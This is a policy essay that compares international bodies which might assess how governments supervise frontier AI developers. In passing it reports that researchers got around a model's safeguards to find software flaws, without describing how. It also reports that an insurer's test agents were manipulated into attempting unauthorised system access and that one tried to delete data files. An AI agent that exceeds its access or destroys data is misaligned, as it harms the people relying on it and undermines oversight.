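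| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Papers from the network of national AI safety and security institutes | Nobody | Nothing, but they offer shared methods for testing models |

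Unlike the Core Principles, none of these sets standards for how governments supervise companies. An assessor could use the California law to check whether a company had published a safety framework, but not whether California employs anyone who can judge the framework's quality. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires member states to set up national authorities. But it leaves the supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission and places no duties on governments outside the EU.

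The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group came mostly from Chinese research institutions, grades the governments of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using five tiers. The top two tiers mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reached those tiers for setting standards, but only about a quarter did for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how developers deploy models.

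The results are not intended as a ranking. They rely only on public information, which showed whether a country had a reporting rule but often not whether anyone reported, so mock compliance is hard to detect. The contributors included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, which build AI models themselves. Still, the exercise shows that it is possible to write criteria for judging governments, although no group of governments has yet agreed to be judged by any.

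A settled text would also have to define the models it covers. Most proposals do this by the amount of computation used in training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so a country could have two developers to supervise under one threshold and two hundred under another.

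Some subjects are more ready for standards than others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reports that the US standards agency thought incident response plans were ready to be standardised, but wanted more basic research on how to explain a model's behaviour.

### Skill and access

FSAP assessors judge bank supervisors rather than banks. Assessors of AI rules would likewise judge whether a national authority can test models and act on the results, without testing the models themselves. They would still need to recognize a good test, and the science of testing models is immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change in the wording of a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. An assessor of bank supervision can open a loan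 file and check whether the borrower is more than 90 days late, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a model is dangerous.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the required tests before release, even if experts disagree about what the results mean.

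Most people with the right skills work for the developers or for a few national institutes. The FATF pilot had trouble finding independent experts on police and courts, even though that field is much larger. An AI program would probably have to borrow staff from the institutes it was assessing, or hire people who had recently left the companies those institutes oversee.

Access may be even harder to get. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company staff to help the testers. No international body has a comparable promise. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that it was unclear whether the US government's framework for frontier models prevented sharing models with foreign governments, and that the framework had still not been published.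 An international team would therefore need permission to read the rules it was assessing.

An AI program could partly copy how the FSAP protects sensitive information, which is to keep drafts confidential and allow deletions from reports before publication. But a leaked method for defeating a model's safeguards could help attackers anywhere, while a leaked bank file mainly endangers one country's banks. A government might therefore show assessors the record of its decisions but withhold the technical evidence behind them. The assessors could then judge whether the authority acted on its test results, but not whether the tests were sound.

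### A mandate

The IMF was able to make stability assessments compulsory in 2010 because its treaty already obliged members to consult on policies that affect exchange rates. To make AI assessments compulsory in the same way, an institution would need a treaty clause broad enough to cover them.

Part of the subject already fits the IMF's mandate. Georgieva (2026) warned in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that incidents involving frontier models could damage confidence and increase risks to financial stability, and that losses from a fall in AI shares could spread around the world. On that basis, IMF staff could ask whether a country's payment system would survive an AI-assisted attack. Asking whether an AI laboratory has adequate safeguards to stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen would go much further beyond the IMF's usual work. A pandemic would be an economic disaster,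 but the IMF does not assess armies even though a war would be one too.

Institutions can expand their mandates, as the IMF did to cover money laundering. A new body would not need an old treaty extended to cover AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI, proposes an agency that would write standards and audit compliance with them. But states would first have to join it, whereas 191 already belong to the IMF.

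### Who can withhold access

An IMF loan gives a government a reason to put up with assessors. For AI, access to models, chips or computing power might do the same. The United States showed in June 2026 how much leverage control over such access can provide.

On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic said that day that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

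Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 resumed only for US-based organisations the government had approved (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

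OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president had disclaimed any mandatory licence in his order of 2 June.

This control over access worked within hours, but a single government held it, and no foreign government had a vote. The order also treated countries with good AI rules the same as countries with none. For an assessment to affect access, Washington would have to tie its export decisions to the results, including results it disliked. It might have to supply a rival that scored well and refuse an ally that scored badly. The IMF doesn't face this problem in the same form because it lends money its members have already committed, whereas no universal institution has a stock of frontier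 models to lend.

Substitutes weaken the lever further. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work. China's developers do this on a large scale. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a strategy of giving the weights away and selling the technology around them. A government deciding whether to accept assessors might reason like this:

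gain from submitting = value of access − value of the best substitute − cost of the assessment and reforms

Suppose access to the best American model is worth 100 to a country, and the assessment and reforms would cost 30. If the best free model is worth 50, the country gains 20 by submitting to the assessment. If the free model improves to 80, the country loses 10 by submitting and will refuse, even though the American model is still worth 100.

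Chips are harder to replace because a few countries control their supply. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest making access to AI technology or computing resources depend on taking part in an international regime. This would matter most to states that want large data centres. If a country that only uses models received a poor grade, withholding them could also backfire, because its hospitals and banks would lose a tool for finding their own security flaws.

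Ho and colleagues also suggest that states could refuse AI products from countries without a certificate, much as they can close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short of international aviation standards. This would put pressure on the states that host developers, whereas IMF loans have rarely put pressure on the countries that write financial rules. It would work only if enough buyers acted together and could do without the products.

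### Assessing three kinds of state

The table shows what an assessor could look for in three hypothetical states: one that hosts frontier developers, one that hosts data centres rented by foreign developers, and one that only uses frontier models.

| Subject | Developer state | Data-centre state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers** | Can an authority test a model and delay its release? | Can it inspect a data centre and refuse a customer? | Can it restrict risky uses at home? |
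| **Information** | Does it see test results and incident reports? | Does it know who rents the chips, and for how long? | Does it know which hospitals and banks depend on which models? |
| **Security** | Could a thief copy the weights? | Could an intruder reach the machines? | Could public services survive an AI-assisted attack? |
| **Emergencies** | Can it make a developer withdraw a model? | Can it shut the machines down? | Can essential services switch to something else? |

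Assessors would have the most to grade in the developer state. If they had visited the United States in July 2026, they would have found an authority with the power to remove a model from the market and the will to use it. They would probably have criticised a letter that gave no specific reasons and, if they had visited in August or later, a framework that nobody outside the process could read. These are ordinary findings about supervision, much like the criticisms of Uzbekistan's central bank law, and assessors could make them without a settled science of AI.

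In the data-centre state, assessors could check whether the authorities would notice a large training run. The computation in a run is roughly:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A training run of that size would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of capacity. An authority that knew who had rented the chips and for how long could estimate the size of the run without seeing the model. It could still miss a developer that split the work among several countries, and it would need help from the developer's home state to learn what the model could do. Supervisors of foreign banks' branches depend on the home supervisor in much the same way.

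States that only use frontier models are the easiest to assess but the least able to make those models safer. Such a state can regulate how its hospitals use a model, but it cannot change how the developer trained the model. Its government may welcome assessors, especially if they bring technical help, and it has few secrets that it would worry about them seeing. An institution under pressure to show progress would be tempted to start with these states.

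Similarly, many countries volunteered for the early FSAPs, but the United States did not. The distortion could be worse for AI. If two of 190 states hosted 90 percent of frontier development and both declined, a program that assessed all the others would cover 99 percent of states but only 10 percent of development.

Developer states are also the ones most likely to write the rules, and they have reasons to refuse assessment. Ho and colleagues mention the fear that inspectors would expose state secrets to adversaries. In finance, the early program could examine Britain, Germany and Japan while the United States and China stayed out. The leading frontier AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, so if those two countries refused, few developer states would be left to assess. The United States accepted an FSAP only after a financial crisis at home. An AI program might also have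 to wait for a crisis, which is a poor plan if the program is meant to prevent one.

### The case for trying anyway

A program limited to willing states could still do some good. Much of the harm from AI-assisted attacks would fall on countries that develop no models, and many seem unprepared. The World Internet Conference found that only about 40 percent of the countries it examined had stable arrangements for responding to incidents, and fewer than 30 percent had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. In finance, assessments were most useful to officials who already wanted to fix weaknesses and needed support at home.

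Trial assessments could also help produce the missing text. The IMF began its trials in January 1999, two years before its Board recognised a list of standards. A trial on incident reporting would be a sensible start, since it needs no access to model weights and governments have a common interest in hearing about failures. Ten assessments would cost less than $7 million at the FSAP's old price of about $668,000 each.

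The main danger is that good grades would falsely reassure people. A user state with excellent grades might still depend entirely on a model that nobody outside its developer had tested properly. Assessors would have to explain with any published grade that it measures the government's work, not the safety of the models.

### Whether assessments would be too slow

Countries on the FSAP's shorter cycle have an assessment about every five years. Ho and colleagues, writing in 2023, cited earlier research that found that the cost of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years:

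cost after *t* years = starting cost × 10^(−*t*/2)

At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train at the time of one assessment would cost about $316,000 by the next. A government might have one developer to supervise at the first visit and hundreds at the second. The American dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days from order to repeal, while Uzbekistan waited nine months after its FSAP mission for the report to be published.

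Writing standards is slow too. Fort notes that the main international standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, but some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want computing thresholds revised as often as every couple of months.

Although frontier models change quickly, assessors would grade the authority that supervises them, whose powers and independence change more slowly. Banks' balance sheets also change every day, so assessors applying the Core Principles judge whether the supervisor would notice the changes. But an authority's skills can go out of date quickly. A team that could competently test the models of 2026 might be unable to test those of 2028, even if its legal powers had not changed.

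More frequent visits would help. The institution could hold a short consultation every year, as the IMF does under Article IV, and send a full team after a serious incident or a major change in the law. This would take more assessors, who are already the scarcest resource.

The text could also have two parts: broad principles that change rarely, and a technical annex on thresholds and tests that a small expert group updates every few months. Fort rates a group of like-minded states high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive group the other way round. Because the annex would change often, countries that had accepted the principles could be judged by tests they had never seen, as happened on a small scale when the FATF amended its rules in 2004. The institution could reduce this problem by applying the annex only to states that host developers or very large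 data centres, since most of the governments that had to keep up with the changes would then be writing them.

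## Which existing institutions could assess countries on frontier AI

No universal institution yet assesses how well a government supervises the companies that build frontier models. The IMF comes closest, because its staff already ask about AI when they examine a country's banks. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a regular meeting on AI in general, but neither examines individual countries. The international bodies with the toughest audits of governments work on aviation and nuclear energy.

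### AI in banks and in the FSAP

The IMF came to the subject largely through cyberattacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an IMF staff note, reports that cybersecurity is already part of the FSAP and of the IMF's technical assistance. It cites a security firm's estimate that intruders now take 29 minutes on average to spread from one computer system to others in the same network, 65 percent less than a year earlier. An FSAP team can ask whether the supervisor makes banks divide their networks to contain a break-in, and whether banks practise recovering from one.

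The IMF has offered to do more of this. In July, Adrian (2026) wrote in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that the IMF could help countries through surveillance, financial-sector assessments and technical assistance. Adrian also wants authorities to map which AI companies their financial systems depend on, and to set minimum resilience standards for the most important ones.

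The FSAP will probably get no closer to AI developers than assessing how a country's supervisor handles banks' reliance on their models. Suppose 30 of a country's 40 banks use the same American model to detect fraud. Assessors could ask whether the supervisor knows this, whether it can demand information from the developer, and whether the banks could cope if the model became unavailable overnight, as Anthropic's models did in June 2026. But the supervisor would treat the developer as a supplier, like a cloud company. It would check whether the service was secure and reliable, but not whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

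The FSB has written a text on AI, but it is for financial firms. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for comment in June, contains 12 practices. Four cover how a firm governs its use of AI, including the board's responsibilities. The other eight cover particular uses, from choosing a model to supervising it and managing outside suppliers.

The final version appeared on 15 October and kept all 12, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). It added material on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In one case study, a life insurer testing its agents found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB wants firms to decide in advance when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to The Express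 Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

An assessor could not grade a country against these practices as they stand. They are voluntary, firms can choose among them, and the FSB says it does not intend them to establish an international standard. If the FSB decided to make them a standard, the text could become a benchmark as the Basel Core Principles did, but it would still not cover the developers of frontier models. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks.

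In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, went further, warning that frontier models could make cyberattacks faster, larger and cheaper. He called on governments to support safe release and deployment of the models "on a global basis" (FSB, 2026). Many countries still have no rules for deploying advanced models, as Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* pointed out. But the FSB, whose expertise is in finance, promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

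Expertise would be a problem for the IMF too. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100 percent on a standard test of hacking ability, so the test could no longer measure the strongest models' ability. Adrian and colleagues warn that supervisors who rely on such scores, or on developers' own certificates, may underestimate what a model can do. IMF assessors would face the same difficulty, and few of them have tested a model. In their note, Adrian and colleagues call the governance of frontier AI "largely voluntary and developer-led" and argue for internationally coordinated oversight, but they do not propose that the IMF provide it.

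Some of the IMF's members would object if it tried to assess countries on frontier AI. In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the IMF spent too much time on climate change, gender and social issues. The Nordic and Baltic countries, which want the IMF to keep to economic stability, might well accept work on AI in banking but not on AI developers' safeguards.

### What readiness indices measure

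The IMF also publishes an AI Preparedness Index, which might look like a ready-made assessment. It covers 174 economies and gives equal weight to four components, each scored from 0 to 1:

index = (digital infrastructure + skills and labor policies + innovation and economic integration + regulation and ethics) ÷ 4

A country that scored 0.9 on each of the first three and 0.1 on regulation would have an index of 0.7, slightly above the average for advanced economies when the IMF introduced the index in 2024. We wouldn't learn much about frontier AI from the regulation score anyway, because it draws on general measures, such as how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and how effective its government is. The index measures whether an economy is in a good position to benefit from AI, so a country could come near the top without employing anyone who can test a model.

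The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* is about AI. Reports in this series review research on how a subject affects developing countries and recommend policies. They can compare countries, but no team visits a government, reads its files and gives it a grade.

Both publications could still help an assessment program decide where to offer technical help, but they would not help it judge the United States or China, which do well on most readiness measures and whose developers pose the hardest questions.

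### The United Nations and its agencies

The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year the panel must summarise the research on what AI can do and what risks it carries, without telling governments what policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

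The Assembly limited both the scientific panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI and gave neither the power to examine a country. The Dialogue's main formal product is a summary by its co-chairs, which does not bind any government. The panel may be more useful to an assessment program. If its scientists agreed on which tests of a model were worth running, assessors would not have to rely on the judgment of an institute in the country they were assessing.

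The United States opposed even this. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, mention the panel when they warn of a "hollowness risk" in new AI mechanisms, and they fear that competing G7-led and China-led systems could split AI standards.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, assesses countries on AI. In 2021 its members, then 193 countries, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Nearly every government therefore helped to approve the text, which was never true of the Basel Committee's or the FATF's standards. To apply the Recommendation, UNESCO developed the Readiness Assessment Methodology. A government that wants an assessment works with UNESCO and an independent expert to answer a long questionnaire on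 five subjects: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. UNESCO then publishes a report with recommendations. About 70 countries have started or finished the process.

The method is good at showing a government what it lacks, such as a data protection law or enough trained officials. But UNESCO wrote the recommendation before ChatGPT existed, and the text mainly covers human rights, fairness, privacy and the environment. The questionnaire would do little to help an assessor find out whether an authority could stop the release of a dangerous model. UNESCO also has no loans to withhold, and the United States is due to leave it at the end of December 2026.

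The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), with 194 members, has a stronger technical background. It writes voluntary standards for communications networks, some of which cover AI. It also publishes a Global Cybersecurity Index, which places countries in five tiers by their laws, technical capacity, organisation, training and cooperation. In 2024 it put 46 countries in the top tier. Governments supply most of the evidence by questionnaire, and ITU staff check it. A similar index for AI would be cheap and could start soon, but like the World Internet Conference's grades, it would mostly show which rules existed on paper.

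The ITU's members have also been careful about its role. In their first resolution on AI, adopted in 2022, they tied the ITU's AI work to telecommunications and information technology. Assessing how a government controls frontier developers would require a much broader reading of that mandate.

### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, has 193 members and is a closer model. Its auditors examine whether a country's aviation authority can keep aircraft safe, just as FSAP assessors examine bank supervisors. They do not inspect the aircraft themselves.

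ICAO began with voluntary audits in 1996 and made them compulsory for all its members from 1999, more than a decade before the IMF did so for some of its own. The auditors ask several hundred standard questions about eight elements of a country's system: its aviation law, detailed regulations, the authority itself, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO then publishes a score:

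effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions scores 70 percent. The score has the same weakness as counting FSAP grades, because the 180 failures could be mostly paperwork or include unsafe airlines. ICAO therefore announces a "significant safety concern" when it finds an immediate danger that the country has not dealt with.

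ICAO's auditors found serious problems in Thailand in early 2015, including in how the country licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding new flights. ICAO announced a significant safety concern in June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new routes to the United States. Thailand created a new aviation authority and made its international airlines go through certification again. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

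ICAO itself had nothing to withhold from Thailand. Other governments acted on the finding because they did not want unsafe aircraft in their own airspace. They would find it much harder to shut out American AI services, because many of their companies depend on those services.

Most of ICAO's eight elements would apply to AI. An assessor could ask whether a country has a law on frontier models, an authority with qualified staff, a procedure for approving releases and a record of following up problems. Technical guidance would be the weak point because the science of testing models is so young. Unlike the early FSAP, ICAO also managed to audit both the United States and China, in 2007, and it scored them on the same scale as every other country.

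ICAO is a less promising host. Its treaty covers civil aviation, so it could reasonably ask how a country supervises AI in air traffic control but not how a country supervises OpenAI. Its auditors would also have to learn a new field.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 180 members and the strongest inspection powers of any of these bodies. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons must let its inspectors check that they have not diverted nuclear material to make them. A large part of this work is accounting:

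material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships out 15 and ends with 104, 1 kilogram is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Small differences can come from measurement errors, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and samples.

The method works because stolen plutonium is missing from the stock. Stocktaking would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original untouched. Chips are more like plutonium, since inspectors can count them and check serial numbers, but a count would not show whether the chips were training a frontier model or serving customers.

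The NPT also treats countries unequally, which an AI program should avoid. Non-nuclear states must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. Under an equivalent rule for AI, countries that had not built frontier models would have to accept inspections, while the countries that had built them would decide what to show inspectors.

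A less famous IAEA program, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, fits AI better. Experienced regulators from several countries examine another country's nuclear regulator against the IAEA's safety standards. The government has to request the review, and the team gives advice, not penalties. The United States and China both hosted one in 2010. Such a review would suit national AI institutes, whose staff could examine one another's work without first giving secrets to a permanent international inspectorate.

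The idea of an IAEA for AI has prominent supporters, though they were not asking the IAEA itself to take on AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of a new agency inspired by the IAEA, but said that only the member states could create one. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI considered such an agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

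### Extending an old body or founding a new one

An existing institution has members, staff and a budget, but its treaty is hard to change. An amendment to the IMF's Articles needs the support of three-fifths of the members, or at least 115 of 191, who together hold at least 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block an amendment alone. An amendment to the IAEA's statute needs acceptance by two-thirds of its members, or about 120 governments.

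The IMF and ICAO both made assessments compulsory without amending their founding treaties. ICAO's members did it by a resolution of their assembly. In their assessments, the IMF could also ask about AI in banks, ICAO about AI in aviation and the IAEA about AI in nuclear plants. This would be useful, and much of it could start without a new treaty. But each institution would examine how a country uses models, and none would examine how the country supervises developers.

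A new body could do that job directly. A 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues compares several kinds of institution, including an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help governments adopt them and possibly monitor compliance.

Trager, Harack and colleagues worked out the assessment part in more detail the same year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their proposed organisation would work as follows:

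1. It would set minimum standards for how a country oversees AI.
2. It would examine countries and certify those that met the standards. It would not certify individual companies or models.
3. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries.
4. They might also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

The pressure on a developer state would depend on which countries enforced the ban. Suppose a country's AI companies earn $100 billion a year, half of it abroad, and the countries enforcing the ban account for 40 percent of foreign sales. Losing the certificate would cost the companies up to $20 billion a year. If only small markets accounting for 4 percent of foreign sales enforced the ban, the loss would be at most $2 billion, which a large developer state could easily accept. Customers in the enforcing countries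 would also lose access to the banned products, so some governments that had promised to enforce the ban would be tempted to make exceptions.

Under the 2025 proposal for an "IAEA for AI", an international agency would monitor and certify national systems of regulation. The main penalty for lacking a certificate would be a ban on importing advanced chips, which is easier to enforce because few companies can make them. The ban would put the most pressure on countries that want large data centres but cannot make the chips for them, and the least on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. It might also encourage China to make more of its own.

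Founding a new body also takes time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, but the IAEA's statute did not come into force until July 1957. The NPT, which made IAEA inspections compulsory for most countries, took effect only in 1970. At the current pace of AI, an agency that took as long to set up could open after the problem it was designed for had changed completely.

A third option is for an existing universal institution to spread a small group's AI standards, as the IMF and World Bank did with financial rules. This would be faster than a new treaty, but the institution would still need a mandate to examine AI developers.

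### What Britain, the United States and China want

Britain is trying to start with the text. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
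- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The middle two could become criteria for assessing governments, because an assessor could check whether a country requires incident reports and whether its law gives independent experts access to developers. The first and last would be hard to grade because they describe results that no authority can yet guarantee.

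Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's expertise. This offer could become a kind of technical assistance, with the same attraction and risk as in finance, since the country paying for the help would also play a large part in writing the rules.

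Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis, according to a Politico analysis retold in ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). In 2009 the G20 could rely on the IMF to assess countries, but the British announcement of the compact names no institution to check whether governments keep their promises. The G20 has no permanent staff, so it would need another body to do the checking. Brown could also count on support from governments that had just watched their banks fail, whereas Burnham is asking governments to act before a comparable disaster.

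*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that his plan needs both the United States and China.

The American position is discouraging. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year later a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (The News International, 2026) describes the same policy.

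Existing institutions may have some room to work on AI. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the United States asked the FSB for its AI practices and held the G20 presidency when the FSB delivered them. The FSB plans to continue its work on safe adoption in 2027. The United States has therefore accepted international work on AI where an existing body limits itself to finance and gives voluntary advice. Divisions within the administration, reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), could also lead to a change in American policy.

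China speaks much more warmly of universal institutions. It wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. But the action plan China published at the same time focused on cooperation, common standards and help for developing countries. China did not offer to let foreign assessors examine how it supervises its own developers, and it is easy for a government to support a universal body that does not inspect anyone.

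The US and Chinese positions have been moving apart. Brookings titled a July 2026 briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Still, both countries have let international teams examine their banks, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators. They accepted these visits where the subject was technical, the standards were well established and the assessors had no power to give orders. A review of how national authorities handle AI incidents could come close to meeting those conditions, but a review of what the most powerful models can do would not.

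### How the candidates compare

On present evidence, the IMF and World Bank are the best choice for assessing AI in finance, and UNESCO and the ITU could help countries that mainly use AI. ICAO has the best method for assessing countries that develop AI, but it has no authority to apply it to them. The table compares the candidates on the five requirements for an assessment program.

| Candidate | Settled text | Skill and access | Mandate | Something countries want | Submission by the states that write the rules |
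|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IMF and World Bank** (191 and 189 members) | None for frontier AI | Strong on bank supervision, weak on testing models | AI in finance | Loans | Yes, in finance |
| **FSB** (24 countries and jurisdictions) | Voluntary practices for financial firms | Members' financial supervisors | AI in finance | Little beyond standing among members | Yes, in finance |
| **UN panel and Dialogue** (193) | None | Scientists, but no access to governments' files | Non-military AI, without country assessments | None | No, and the United States opposed the panel |
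| **UNESCO** (194) | Ethics recommendation of 2021 | Strong on ethics and policy, weak on testing models | Ethics of AI | Advice and some donor-funded help | No, and the United States is leaving |
| **ITU** (194) | Technical standards, none for supervising developers | Networks and cybersecurity | Telecommunications and information technology | Technical help | Only through its cybersecurity index |
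| **ICAO** (193) | Aviation standards only | Experienced in auditing regulators, not in AI | Civil aviation | Access to other countries' airspace, which those countries control | Yes, in aviation |
| **IAEA** (about 180) | Nuclear standards only | Inspectors with strong legal access, not in AI | Nuclear energy | Nuclear trade and technical help | Partly, because nuclear powers choose which sites to offer |
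| **A new agency** (no members yet) | It would have to write one | It would have to recruit, probably from national institutes | Whatever its founders agree | Chips and export markets, if members enforce the rules | Only if the United States and China join |
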